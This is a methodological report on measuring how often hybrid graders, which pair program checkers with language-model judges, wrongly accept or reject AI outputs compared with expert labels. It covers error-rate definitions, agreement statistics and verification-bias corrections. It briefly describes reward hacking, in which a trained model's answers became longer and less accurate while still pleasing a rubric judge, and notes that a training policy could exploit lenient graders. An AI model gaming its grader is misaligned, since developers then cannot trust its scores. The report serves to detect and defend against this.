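# Measuring the error rates of hybrid graders against expert judgment

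## What a hybrid grader is and what counts as an error

A grader is a procedure that decides whether an AI system's output is good enough. For some tasks, a short program can do this by comparing an answer with an answer key or running code against a set of tests. For tasks without a single right answer, developers often use a language model with a written list of requirements, called a rubric. A hybrid grader uses a program, the *checker*, for whatever a program can settle and a language model, the *judge*, for the rest.

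Graders produce scores for benchmarks and for training models. In reinforcement learning, the model in training (the *policy*) writes several outputs for the same task, and the grader scores each one. The training algorithm then makes outputs that scored above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. It therefore also reinforces incorrect outputs that the grader accepts, as Gupta and Joshi (2026) note in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of grader errors.

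It matters how often a grader accepts bad work or rejects good work, and measuring this requires a standard to compare the grader against. The best standard available is usually the *expert label*, the verdict of a person who knows the field.

### Why a program can check only part of the work

One question in *NumTrace* (Zhu, White and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark about US company filings, is how many shares of Take-Two Interactive the Point72 investment group held at the end of 2022. OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra answered 256. That number appears in a filing, but it is the holding of one firm in the group. The whole group held 2,854,645 shares. A program that only looks for the number in the source document accepts the answer, while a program that compares it with a reference answer rejects it.

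Reference answers catch most, but not all, claims in which an AI agent copies or computes a number correctly but attaches it to the wrong company, period, unit or quantity. Across three agents, Zhu and colleagues found 374 such claims that could be compared with a numeric reference answer. In 37 of them, mostly claims with the wrong period, the number matched the reference answer anyway, so an answer-matching program passes all 37.

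A full data analysis can go wrong in more ways than a single figure can. *DAComp* (Lei, Meng and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of data engineering and data analysis, describes an agent that searched one column of a table where the task required two, and so analysed 9,073 records instead of 11,838. Another agent took a simple average of prices where it needed a revenue-weighted one. A program with the right reference figures could catch either mistake. It would not catch the errors in the third case, in which an agent studying students with suicidal thoughts computed every statistic correctly but repeated the figures instead of profiling the students at high risk, and left out a required safety disclaimer.

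Lei and colleagues run the code from deterministic engineering tasks and compare the results with reference results, and they give open-ended analyses to a judge. Their rubrics allow for roughly 13 valid solution paths per analysis task, because competent analysts would approach the same question differently. The judge picks the path closest to what the agent did and applies only that path's criteria.

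Programs can also be stricter than experts. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on multi-stage analyses, compares an automatic score of the agents' computations with blinded expert audits of 60 task units. When the right decision was not to go ahead, the automatic score put the agents' accuracy at 17%, while the experts put it at 50%. This gap can arise because an agent may run an invalid calculation but leave it out of the final report. When going ahead was right, the automatic score was higher than the experts' (90% against 75%). The sample is small, but a program that was simply too harsh or too lenient would be unlikely to produce gaps in both directions.

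### How checker and judge divide the work

A hybrid grader usually divides the work by *criterion*, meaning one separately graded requirement in a rubric. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) train a model to answer questions about images, tasks they call "partially verifiable". If a criterion asks for a definite value, such as a time or an option letter, a language model extracts that value from the response and a program compares it with the target. The language model isn't shown the target because it might copy it. A judge grades all other criteria.

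They also rule out programmatic checks that only confirm a language model's answer. For example, a developer could turn a complicated criterion into a yes-or-no question, let a language model answer it, and have a program confirm that the answer was "yes". This would look like a programmatic check, but the language model would make the only real decision. Anyone who measures a checker should look for such components, because they have a judge's error rates.

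*ClawGym* (2026) makes a similar division for agents that work with files and tools, using code to test requirements that have a definite answer and a rubric to assess qualities such as clarity, faithfulness and completeness. The judge's verdicts on separate criteria must then be combined into one score. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes a common rule, which adds up the weights of the criteria that the response meets and divides by the total of the positive weights. Criteria that describe bad behaviour carry negative weights. A developer who wants an accept or reject decision can set a pass mark on that score.

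### A running example

In this example, which uses invented counts to keep the arithmetic simple, an AI agent writes 1,000 data-analysis reports. Experts read every report and find 400 sound and 600 unsound. The checker tests whether the final number matches the reference answer and whether the file has the right format, and accepts 380 of the sound reports and 180 of the unsound ones. The judge reads the method and the claims, and accepts 360 sound reports and 120 unsound ones. The two components overlap as follows.

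| | Sound | Unsound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checker and judge both accept | 342 | 90 | 432 |
| Only the checker accepts | 38 | 90 | 128 |
| Only the judge accepts | 18 | 30 | 48 |
| Neither accepts | 2 | 390 | 392 |
| All reports | 400 | 600 | 1,000 |

The 90 unsound reports that only the checker accepts have the right number but either a bad method or claims that do not follow from the number. The 18 sound reports that only the judge accepts might be good analyses whose files the checker could not parse. Both the checker and the judge accept another 90 unsound reports.

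There are two basic ways to combine the verdicts. A *gate* accepts a report only if both the checker and the judge accept it. *Ignorance or Incompetence?* (2026) uses a strict version, multiplying the 0-or-1 verdicts on all criteria so that a single failure makes the score zero. A *fallback* accepts a report if either component accepts it. *SearchArt* (2026) comes close to this with a reward that applies fixed rules first and uses a language model when the rules are inconclusive. How often each combination errs depends on how much the two components' mistakes fall on the same reports.

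### The error rates and their denominators

A *false positive* is an unsound report that the grader accepts, and a *false negative* is a sound report that it rejects. There are several reasonable denominators for turning either count into a rate.

| Measure | Definition | Checker | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate (FPR) | share of unsound reports that the grader accepts | 180/600 = 30% | 120/600 = 20% |
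| False negative rate (FNR) | share of sound reports that the grader rejects | 20/400 = 5% | 40/400 = 10% |
| False discovery rate | share of accepted reports that are unsound | 180/560 = 32.1% | 120/480 = 25% |
| False omission rate | share of rejected reports that are sound | 20/440 = 4.5% | 40/520 = 7.7% |
| Youden's J | 1 − FPR − FNR | 0.65 | 0.70 |

FPR and FNR are error rates among items with a given expert verdict, while the false discovery and false omission rates are error rates among items with a given grader verdict. Medical statistics uses the complements of these four rates: sensitivity is 1 − FNR, specificity is 1 − FPR, positive predictive value is 1 minus the false discovery rate, and negative predictive value is 1 minus the false omission rate.

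The *base rate* is the share of all outputs that are truly good, here 400 of 1,000, or 40%. A change in the base rate changes the false discovery and false omission rates even if the FPR and FNR stay the same. Suppose the agent improves, so that 800 of its next 1,000 reports are sound, while the checker keeps its FPR of 30% and its FNR of 5%. The checker now accepts 760 sound and 60 unsound reports. Its false discovery rate drops from 32.1% to 7.3%, and its false omission rate climbs from 4.5% to 22.2%. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* makes the same point about diagnostic tests: predictive values vary with how common a disease is, whereas sensitivity and specificity are generally considered stable for a given test. For a grader, that stability is an assumption, and it fails if the agent's remaining mistakes are subtler than its old ones.

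Youden's J, which W. J. Youden proposed in 1950 for diagnostic tests, combines FPR and FNR into one number. A perfect grader has a J of 1, a grader that accepts good and bad work equally often has a J of 0, and a grader that accepts bad work more often than good has a negative J. J is harder to inflate than accuracy. If 90% of reports are sound, a grader that accepts everything is right 90% of the time, but its FPR is 100% and its J is 0. In the running example, the judge has a higher J than the checker (0.70 to 0.65), even though it rejects twice as many sound reports. J gives FPR and FNR equal weight, so a developer who cares more about one of them may reasonably prefer the component with the lower J. This report uses J partly because random errors multiply the training signal by J, as Gupta and Joshi explain.

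### Why published error rates do not line up

The checker in the example accepts 180 unsound reports. That is 30% of the unsound reports, 32.1% of the accepted reports and 18% of all reports. A paper might give any of these as the percentage of "false positives".

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) compares judges with a *reference panel*, a group of strong models whose joint verdict stands in for expert labels. For GPT-4o-mini on medical questions, it reports 82.9% agreement with the panel, 10.3% false positives and 6.8% false negatives. The paper calls the last two figures rates, but the three add up to 100%, so each must be a share of all verdicts. The FPR is the 10.3% divided by the share of criteria that the panel rejected, so it would be 20.6% if the panel rejected half of them and 41.2% if it rejected a quarter.

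Other studies divide the errors by the number of answers the grader accepted or rejected. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026), which trains a model to write code with unit tests as the reward, 8.82% of the rewarded outputs are false positives. This is a false discovery rate. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of 226,000 answers that a rule-based checker had rejected, 38.5% of which were correct. This is a false omission rate, and the FNR also depends on how many correct answers the checker accepted. About 87,000 of the rejected answers were correct, so the FNR would be 8% if the checker had also accepted a million correct answers, and about 30% if it had accepted 200,000.

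The meaning of "positive" can vary between papers. *PROBE* (2026), a study of whether AI agents comply with rules, counts a flagged violation as a positive, whereas this report counts a pass as a positive. On 207 cases that humans had also labelled, the judge in *PROBE* produced 121 false positives and 4 false negatives. The 121 are 73% of the cases that humans had cleared, 76% of the judge's flags and 58% of the whole set. In this report's terms they are false *negatives*, because the judge rejected good work, and the FPR is 4 out of 42 real violations, or 9.5%. A reader who took the paper's "false positives" in this report's sense would conclude that the judge is far too lenient, when it is actually far too strict.

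Medicine has had the same problem with terminology for longer. *Large Language Models in Adverse Drug Reaction Detection and Pharmacovigilance*, a review of systems that look for drug side effects, gives the formulas for the false positive rate and the false discovery rate and warns that the terms are "not interchangeable". *New patient-oriented summary measure of net total gain in certainty* uses "false positive rate" for both and distinguishes them by abbreviating one in lower case and the other in capitals.

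Even if every figure had the same denominator, some of them would not be comparable, because they use different reference standards and different outputs. Trevethan (2017), in *Sensitivity, Specificity, and Predictive Values*, argues that sensitivity and specificity should usually describe a test relative to a reference standard, and agreement with three language models is a different standard from agreement with physicians. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) reports the precision (1 minus the false discovery rate) and recall (1 minus the FNR) of each judge on the outputs of the policy trained with that judge, so a gap between two judges may partly be a gap between two sets of outputs. It is safest for a study to publish the four raw counts, from which a reader can work out every rate in the table above.

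### Wrong verdicts, wrong references and wrong specifications

When a grader and an expert disagree, the fault may lie in the grader's verdict, the reference answer, or the task's criteria. Suppose a task asks for a company's sales growth and the answer key has 12.4%. If the checker rejects a report that gives 0.124 because its code doesn't treat the two as equal, that is a *wrong verdict*, and better code fixes it. If the checker rejects a report that gives 14.1%, and an expert finds that the key came from a superseded table and 14.1% is correct, the comparison worked as designed but the key contains a *wrong reference answer*. If the task never stated whether to measure growth over the calendar year or the fiscal year, and each gives a different, defensible figure, that is a *specification error*. It remains even if every verdict on the criteria is right.

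Wrong verdicts can be common enough to distort a whole evaluation. Zhu and colleagues examined a sample of the claims by Anthropic's Claude that their automatic scorer had marked as failing, and found 18 kinds of scoring fault, such as misreading dates in free text. After they fixed these, the share of Claude's claims that passed the check on what a number refers to rose from 70.8% to 93.8% on the same outputs.

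Reference answers also need checking. A financial analyst who checked 853 entries in an early version of that benchmark's answer key found 33 of them wrong, and the team corrected them. Even a flawless checker will sometimes disagree with an answer key that is wrong 4% of the time. *Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) tests methods for checking translations of mathematics into formal code. Its proposed method accepted three items that one dataset had labelled incorrect, and expert review found that two of the three were correct. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* audited 2,821 false positives, which were programs that passed the training tests but failed a more thorough set, and confirmed only 47.6% as wrong code. The rest included acceptable programs that failed because of a defective test in the thorough set. A grader's measured error rate therefore partly reflects errors in the standard.

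Specification errors often begin in the wording of the task. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) lists common causes: no rule for rounding, no instruction on whether to answer in percent or decimals, and terms like "average" that have several technical meanings. Rubrics can also leave out something important. Mahmoud and colleagues trained a model against a medical rubric, using a strong judge as the grader. Judges who had the rubric preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's on 85.8% of prompts, while judges from the same panel without the rubric preferred the original model's on 78.4%. More accurate verdicts on the rubric's criteria would not remove this disagreement, because the trained model's answers had become longer and less accurate in ways the rubric barely penalised.

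The question that experts answer determines which of these faults an evaluation can detect. If they judge whole reports, as in the running example, a specification error counts against the grader like any other, so an unsound report that meets every criterion is a false positive. If they judge one criterion at a time, they agree with the grader on that same report, and the grader looks better than it is.

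## Collecting expert labels that can serve as the standard

It is usually worth having experts judge the same reports both as a whole and on each criterion. How far a developer can trust those verdicts depends on the instructions, whether the experts work independently, and how often they disagree.

### What the experts should label

Suppose a task in the running example asks how much a retailer's online sales grew in 2025, and why. The reference answer is 12.4%. The agent's report gives 12.4% in the right file format and attributes the growth to a discount campaign because sales rose after it began. But in the same data, sales grew just as fast in regions where the retailer ran no campaign. An expert would find the number and the format correct, the causal claim unsupported, and the report as a whole unsound.

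The checker accepts this report, which is a false positive when compared with the expert's overall verdict but correct on the narrower question the checker was built to answer. Comparing the checker with the overall verdict shows how much bad work would get through if the developer relied on the checker alone, and comparing it on the narrower question shows whether its code needs repair.

The two comparisons can give very different results. The checker in the running example accepts 180 unsound reports, for an FPR of 30%. Suppose the experts also label the number and format separately, and find both correct in 171 of the 180. The checker made a mistake on only 9 of them, and the other 171 have faults it does not check for. A developer who knew only the 30% figure might spend weeks repairing code that works. Turning the 9 into a rate requires a count of how many of the 1,000 reports have a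 wrong number or format, which only the separate labels provide.

The judge needs its own label for the same reason. If an agent analyses the data well but mistypes the final figure, the report is unsound, but a judge that assesses only the method and the claims is right to accept it. The overall verdict is still necessary, because labels on single criteria cannot expose specification errors.

*FinReasoning* (Zhu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of Chinese financial research tasks, also scores the final answer separately from the fields and rows the model retrieved on questions that require a database. A right answer reached by an invalid route therefore does not earn full marks. Experts applied the same rule when they reviewed the benchmark's reference answers, checking the date ranges and record identifiers as well as the number.

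Labels on single criteria also reveal errors that don't show up in the overall verdict. *iPrefBench* (Ning, Cheng et al., 2026), a test of phone agents that handle incomplete requests, compared a judge with human annotators on 100 task attempts. The judge agreed with the annotators on 95.7% of criteria and 97.0% of verdicts on whole tasks. Each task has about five criteria, so roughly 20 disagreements about criteria changed only 3 task verdicts. A task succeeds only if every criterion is met, so a wrong verdict on one criterion makes no difference if the agent has already failed another. These errors therefore matter less to a developer who uses the strict pass or fail than to one who uses the share of criteria met as a training reward, where every wrong verdict changes the score.

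### How to run the labelling

The instructions should state what counts as a pass, what evidence experts may use, and how to treat borderline cases, such as a figure rounded differently from the reference. Experts should also see the same material as the grader. For example, the judge in *iPrefBench* receives the time on the simulated phone, because without it nobody could tell whether the agent had booked the right day for "tomorrow".

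It helps to begin with a pilot in which the experts label a few dozen outputs and compare notes, so that the developer can rewrite any instruction that they read differently. When the two experts behind *FinReasoning* discussed their disagreements, they also clarified the rules for borderline cases. It is better to do this in a pilot, because if the rules change halfway through the real labelling, the experts need to go back over their earlier labels.

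At least two experts should then label each output without seeing each other's verdicts or the grader's. With only one expert, there is no way to tell the expert's mistakes from the grader's. If experts see the grader's verdict, a fluent explanation of the score can persuade them to agree when they otherwise would not, and this would make the grader look more accurate than it is.

Next, the experts settle their disagreements, or a third expert does. Suppose each of two experts gives the right verdict on 95% of 1,000 reports, and their mistakes are independent. They will disagree on about 95 reports, and both will be wrong on two or three. Careful review of those 95 therefore removes nearly all the errors in the labels. Real experts will do worse, because a difficult report tends to mislead both of them, and people with the same training may make the same mistakes. Zhu and colleagues also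 had at least one expert recheck every item that the team had revised. The developer should keep the original labels as well as the settled ones, because the original labels are the only record of how much the experts disagreed.

Experts also need a way to say "cannot tell", because some reports leave out the information needed to decide, and a forced verdict on them is close to random. Ning and colleagues included this option when they checked whether the model that simulates the user in their benchmark gave well-grounded replies, and they counted every "can't tell" as a failure. That conservative choice is reasonable for a simulated user, but it can distort a grader's error rates. Suppose that 20 of the 600 reports labeled unsound in the running example are really undecidable, and that the checker accepts all 20. The checker's FPR is 30% if those 20 count as unsound and 160/580, or 27.6%,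 if the developer leaves them out. It is best to publish both figures, along with the number of undecided cases.

### How to measure agreement between experts

*Raw agreement* is the share of items on which two experts give the same verdict. It can be high by chance, because two experts who each pass almost everything will agree on almost everything, even if neither has read the reports.

*Cohen's kappa* (κ) corrects for this. If p_o is the raw agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance, then

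κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e).

The chance agreement p_e is the product of the two experts' pass rates plus the product of their fail rates. A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and a κ of 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

Now suppose two experts label 200 reports from a strong agent, and almost all of the reports pass.

| | Second expert passes | Second expert fails |
|---|---|---|
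| First expert passes | 188 | 5 |
| First expert fails | 5 | 2 |

The two experts agree on 190 of the 200 reports, or 95%. Each passes 193 reports, or 96.5%, so the agreement expected by chance, p_e, is 0.965² + 0.035², or about 0.932. This makes Cohen's κ about 0.26, which most readers would take as a sign of poor labels. With a weaker agent, the experts might both pass 95 reports, both fail 95, and split on 10. Raw agreement would still be 95%, but p_e would be 0.5 and κ would be 0.90.

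Some statisticians think κ is too harsh when nearly all items fall in one category. *AC1*, a statistic proposed by Kilem Gwet, uses the same formula with a different estimate of chance agreement. For two categories, it sets p_e to 2π(1 − π), where π is the average of the two experts' pass rates. This value is at most 0.5 and shrinks as the verdicts become more lopsided. For the 200 reports in the table, p_e is 2 × 0.965 × 0.035, or 0.068, and AC1 is about 0.95. In the evenly split case, AC1 is 0.90, the same as κ.

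It would be a mistake to publish the 0.95 without the 0.26. At least one expert failed 12 of the 200 reports, but both experts failed only 2 of those 12. The experts agree very well about good work but hardly at all about bad work, which is the work used to measure a grader's FPR. The four counts in the table show this problem, and a reader can calculate any of the statistics from them.

The effect also appears in real data, though it is milder. The two *FinReasoning* experts marked each of the benchmark's 4,800 items as valid or invalid and agreed on 4,624 (96.3%). The corresponding κ is about 0.74, and AC1 would be 0.96.

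### How much agreement to expect from a grader

A grader that agrees with an expert 85% of the time could be excellent or poor, depending on how often two experts agree with each other. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) make this point in *AltRA-Test* about the common practice of comparing a model with the majority vote of human annotators. Individual annotators also depart from the majority, so a model's score is hard to interpret without knowing what a person would score. An evaluation should therefore report expert–expert agreement alongside grader–expert agreement, using the same statistic on the same outputs.

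A grader can agree with experts more often than they agree with each other, although expert–expert agreement is often called a ceiling. The two experts described earlier, who are each right 95% of the time, agree with each other on 90.5% of reports, while a perfect grader would agree with either of them on 95%. In many of the cases where Omar and colleagues judged that a model could replace an annotator, substituting the model's label for the annotator's raised the panel's agreement.

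Expert mistakes also cause correct grades to be counted as errors. Suppose one such expert labels the 1,000 reports in the running example, wrongly failing 20 of the 400 sound ones and wrongly passing 30 of the 600 unsound ones. Measured against these labels, a perfect grader has an FPR of 20/590, or 3.4%, and an FNR of 30/410, or 7.3%. A developer who measures an FPR of 3% against a single expert therefore can't be sure that the grader has made any false positives.

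*FDABench* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports both kinds of agreement. The benchmark has 2,007 data-analysis tasks, a third of which ask for a written report. Its hybrid grader checks database queries by exact text match, with a language model as the fallback, and uses a language model to score the other qualities of a report as 0, 0.5 or 1. Three experts independently scored 200 sampled tasks. Wang and colleagues measured agreement with *Krippendorff's alpha*, which is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. Unlike Cohen's kappa, it can handle more than two raters.

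| Task type | Expert–expert alpha | Judge–expert alpha |
|---|---|---|
| Written report | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Multiple choice, several answers | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| Multiple choice, one answer | 0.94 | 0.93 |

The judge comes close to the experts, and the gap is widest on the most open-ended work, as expected. However, Wang and colleagues describe the judge's figure as agreement with the experts' consensus. If so, the two columns are not quite comparable. A consensus contains fewer mistakes than one person's labels, so a good judge will agree with it more easily, and the real gap between the judge and a single expert may be larger than 0.05.

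Alpha also doesn't show whether a judge is too generous or too strict. Either kind of judge can score 0.76, so the table gives neither an FPR nor an FNR. It also doesn't separate disagreements caused by the exact-match check from those caused by the language model that takes over when the match fails, and a developer would need that breakdown to improve the grader. The sample of 200 is also small, and only about 67 were reports if it had the same mix of tasks as the full benchmark.

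The validation of the judges in *FinReasoning* is larger, but its κ values measure how well the experts agreed with each other about the judges' outputs. Zhu and colleagues had two financial experts, each with 5 to 10 years of experience, review 11,400 outputs from two judge models. The experts saw the judge's scores and explanation alongside the answer, and marked each of the judge's outputs as valid or invalid. The κ was 0.79 for tasks about finding and correcting errors in financial texts, and 0.76 for open-ended analysis. Both values could have been just as high if the experts had marked most of the judges' outputs invalid.

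The underlying counts are more useful. The experts endorsed about 93% of the judge's outputs on the error-correction tasks and 85% to 87% on the analysis tasks. But the experts had already seen the judge's reasoning, and "invalid" covers both scores that were too high and scores that were too low, so we can't recover either error rate. The experts agreed with each other on 6,552 of 6,840 error-correction cases, which is 95.8% but was miscalculated as 97.25%, and the correction lowers κ to about 0.68. Zhu and colleagues also used the reviewed cases to set each judge's weight in the combined score. That score would need a test on fresh cases, since it will tend to look better on the ones used to set its weights.

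*iPrefBench* has no measure of agreement between human annotators to compare its judge's figures against, because two people each annotated 50 of the 100 attempts, with no overlap. The judge's κ of 0.89 on single criteria is high by any usual standard, and phone tasks with definite outcomes are probably easier to label than financial analysis. Still, having both people annotate even 20 of the same attempts would have given a rough idea of how much of the judge's remaining disagreement with the labels was due to differences between annotators.

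### Testing whether a judge can replace an expert

Comparing two agreement figures by eye doesn't show how large a gap is acceptable or whether the gap is just noise. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a statistical procedure for deciding whether a model can replace a human annotator.

Suppose experts A, B and C all label the same 100 reports. The developer sets A aside and measures how well A and the judge each agree with B and C. If the judge does about as well as A, it could have taken A's place. The developer then repeats this with B set aside, and again with C. Because model labels are much cheaper than expert labels, the test allows the judge to fall short of each expert by a small margin, which the developer sets in advance according to the type of annotator. The judge passes a comparison only if the data rule out a shortfall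 larger than the margin, so even a good judge will fail if there are very few reports.

The procedure requires the same people to label every item, which is often impractical. Omar and colleagues found that 11 of the 20 datasets they used did not meet the requirements of the existing tests. Their version works with any set of items that each have at least three human labels:

1. Draw a random sample of items, allowing repeats, and draw three human labels for each.
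2. Compute the agreement among the human labels.
3. Replace one human label per item with the model's label, and compute the agreement again.
4. Add the margin to the change in agreement, and repeat the whole process many times.
5. Accept the model if the result is above zero in at least about 95% of the repetitions.

By default, the margin is a tenth of the human disagreement. If the experts' alpha is 0.80, their disagreement is 0.20 and the margin is 0.02, so the panel that includes the model may score as low as 0.78. In simulations, about 100 items were enough for reliable decisions.

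Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. With a standard prompt, the models passed in 71 of 201 model-dataset pairs, or 35%. With the best of five prompting methods for each model, they passed in 95, or 47%. The result depended mainly on the dataset, so a judge that passes on medical questions may well fail on data analysis, and developers have to run the test on their own task.

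There are three reasons not to rely on this test alone for a grader. First, the margin grows with the experts' disagreement. If their alpha is 0.40, the allowed loss is 0.06 instead of 0.02, so a careless panel makes the test easier to pass. (Omar and colleagues advise against using the test if human agreement is below 0.2.) Second, the test can't detect mistakes that the model shares with the annotators. Third, the test gives only a yes or no about agreement, so a judge can pass even if nearly all of its errors are false positives, which a policy in training may learn to exploit. Passing is good evidence that a judge is about as reliable as a typical member of the panel, but the developer still has to measure its FPR and FNR.

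### Using a strong model as the standard

Expert time is expensive, so some developers use the verdicts of a strong language model instead. Mahmoud and colleagues, for example, used their three-model reference panel. In *General-Reasoner*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2025) used a single model, Google's Gemini-2.0-Flash. They were training a policy on questions from fields such as physics and finance, where a correct answer can take many forms, and they needed an automatic grader to compare the policy's short answers with reference answers. On 50,000 answers that Gemini had judged correct, a rule-based checker agreed with Gemini 22.2% of the time, and a small language model they had trained for the job agreed 78.7% of the time.

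If Gemini's verdicts are right, the checker's FNR is 77.8% and the small model's is 21.3%. Gemini's own mistakes are unlikely to explain the difference. Even if a tenth of the 50,000 answers were actually wrong and the checker had correctly rejected all of them, it would still have rejected about 75% of the remaining 45,000. Some of the checker's mistakes are also obvious. In one published example, it rejected "4.9 N·m" because the reference answer was "4.9 J", although a newton-metre of work is a joule.

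These figures don't measure false positives, because Gemini had accepted every answer in the sample. A program that accepted everything would have scored 100%. But the small model's FNR is 56.5 points lower than the checker's, so its Youden's J is higher unless its FPR is at least 56.5 points higher. That seems unlikely, but a developer who worries about a policy exploiting the grader may care more about the FPR than about J.

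Another problem is that Ma and colleagues trained the small model on Gemini's verdicts. Some of its agreement with Gemini may therefore come from copying Gemini's habits, including bad ones, and only labels from another source could show how much. One comparison that doesn't use Gemini as the standard is between policies trained with each grader. After 120 training steps, a policy trained on the small model's verdicts scored 60.1% on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of academic knowledge and reasoning, while one trained on the checker's verdicts scored 58.1%. The small model does seem to be the better grader, though the gain is modest for such a large gap in FNR.

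Adding a second strong model doesn't solve the problem if the two models make the same mistakes. In *FinReasoning*, the scores from the two judges, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, had a correlation of 0.94, but Qwen3-235B gave consistently higher scores, and each judge tended to favour models from its own family. DeepSeek-V3 had also written the reference answers for the open-ended questions, which, as Zhu and colleagues acknowledge, may have built its stylistic preferences into the standard. High correlation between models is good evidence that they rank systems in a similar order, but weak evidence about how many bad answers either of them would accept.

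Ning and colleagues checked their judge, Claude Sonnet 5, against both human annotators and another model. Claude agreed with the annotators on 95.7% of criteria and with Gemini 3.7 Flash on 95.9%. These similar rates don't establish that Gemini could have replaced the annotators, because Gemini and the annotators could have disagreed with Claude on entirely different criteria. To find out, the developer would have to compare Gemini with the annotators directly.

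A strong model is still a cheap way to find likely errors, especially correct answers that a rigid checker has rejected. If a developer wants to use its verdicts as the standard, experts should label a random sample of the outputs it judged. The sample has to include outputs on which the strong model and the grader agree, because reviewing only the disagreements would miss every mistake the two share.

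## Choosing which outputs to label and estimating the rates

In the running example, experts read all 1,000 reports. In practice they may have time for only a few hundred, and how the developer picks those reports determines which error rates the developer can estimate from the labels.

### Labelling only accepted outputs or only disagreements

Suppose the experts read only the 560 reports that the checker accepted, perhaps because customers see only those. They find 180 unsound, so the false discovery rate is 32.1%. The FPR and FNR depend on how many of the 440 rejected reports are sound, which is unknown, so the developer can only set limits on them. If every rejected report were unsound, the FPR would be 180/620, or 29%, and the FNR would be 0%. If every rejected report were sound, the FPR would be 100% and the FNR would be 440/820, or 54%.

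Labeling only accepted outputs is still enough to compare two graders' FPRs. Suppose the experts read all 608 reports that the checker or the judge accepted, and find that the checker accepted 180 unsound reports and the judge 120. Both FPRs are divided by the total number of unsound reports, so the checker's FPR is 1.5 times the judge's. But that total is unknown because the experts haven't read the reports both graders rejected, so the FPRs could be 30% and 20%, or 60% and 40%.

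Labeling only the 176 reports on which the checker and the judge disagree also gives misleading error rates. One of the two must be wrong on each of these reports, and the sample leaves out the 732 reports that both got right, as well as the 90 unsound ones that both accepted. Of the 176 reports, 120 are unsound and 56 are sound. The checker accepted 90 of the 120 unsound reports, for an estimated FPR of 75% instead of the true 30%. The judge rejected 38 of the 56 sound reports, for an estimated FNR of 68% instead of the true 10%.

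The bias is harder to notice if the experts read some of the rejected reports too. Suppose they read all 560 accepted reports and a random 44 of the 440 rejected ones, and find that 2 of the 44 are sound. Counting the labels directly gives an FPR of 180/222, or 81%, and an FNR of 2/382, or 0.5%. Medical researchers call this *verification bias*, because doctors often verify a diagnosis only in patients who tested positive. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* describes how it makes sensitivity look too high and specificity too low. For a grader, the estimated FNR is too low and the estimated FPR is too high.

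Colin Begg and Robert Greenes published a correction in 1983. It scales up the labels separately for accepted and rejected outputs. Each of the 44 labels stands for 10 rejected reports, so the 2 sound and 42 unsound ones become 20 and 420. The FPR is then 180/600, or 30%, and the FNR is 20/400, or 5%. In general, if *a* is the share of outputs that the grader accepts, *d* its false discovery rate and *o* its false omission rate, then

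FPR = a·d / (a·d + (1 − a)(1 − o))

FNR = (1 − a)·o / ((1 − a)·o + a(1 − d)).

Correcting for verification bias can reverse a conclusion. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, describe a hypothetical cancer scan of 500 people. A biopsy is done on 75 of the 100 people with abnormal scans but only 40 of the 400 with normal scans. Using only the people who had biopsies, sensitivity is 91% and specificity is 58%. After the correction, sensitivity is 57% and specificity is 91%.

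The method assumes that an output's chance of being in the sample depends only on the grader's verdict. *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* explains that the predictive values, which the formulas use, are unbiased under this condition. If the experts pick the rejected reports that look most promising, the share of sound reports in the sample will be too high, and so will the corrected FNR. The developer should therefore use a random number generator to choose the outputs.

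### A stratified sample of the running example

A hybrid grader produces two verdicts for each output. *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* describes how to extend the Begg–Greenes method to several tests, and the same idea works here. The developer sorts the outputs into four cells by their combination of verdicts, labels a random sample from each cell, and weights each sample back to its cell's full size. Survey researchers call this a *stratified sample*.

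Suppose the experts label 100 reports from each of the three larger cells and all 48 reports that only the judge accepts, for a total of 348. A typical result would be as follows.

| Cell | Reports | Labelled | Sound | Unsound | Weight per label | Estimated unsound in cell |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both accept | 432 | 100 | 79 | 21 | 4.32 | 90.7 |
| Only the checker accepts | 128 | 100 | 30 | 70 | 1.28 | 89.6 |
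| Only the judge accepts | 48 | 48 | 18 | 30 | 1.00 | 30.0 |
| Neither accepts | 392 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 3.92 | 392.0 |
| All | 1,000 | 348 | 127 | 221 | | 602.3 |

To estimate a grader's FPR, the developer adds up the estimated unsound reports in the cells it accepts and divides by the estimated total. If cell *h* has N_h outputs and the experts find a share u_h of its labelled outputs unsound, then

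FPR = Σ(accepted cells) N_h·u_h / Σ(all cells) N_h·u_h.

The judge accepts the first and third cells, so its estimated FPR is (90.7 + 30)/602.3, or 20.0%. The FNR is calculated the same way, with the share of sound outputs in place of u_h and the rejected cells in the numerator. Omitting the weights would be a serious mistake, as the middle column shows.

| Rate | Weighted estimate | Raw share of labels | True value |
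|---|---|---|---|
| Checker FPR | 29.9% | 41.2% | 30% |
| Checker FNR | 4.5% | 14.2% | 5% |
| Judge FPR | 20.0% | 23.1% | 20% |
| Judge FNR | 9.7% | 23.6% | 10% |

The weighted estimates also need an interval. If n_h is the number of labels in cell *h*, U is the estimated total of unsound outputs, and A_h is 1 if the grader accepts the cell and 0 if it doesn't, the variance is approximately

Var(FPR) ≈ (1/U²) · Σ N_h(N_h − n_h) · u_h(1 − u_h)/(n_h − 1) · (A_h − FPR)².

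A 95% interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 times the square root of the variance. This gives 16.0% to 24.1% for the judge's FPR and 26.3% to 33.5% for the checker's. A cell that the experts label completely adds nothing to the variance, because N_h − n_h is zero.

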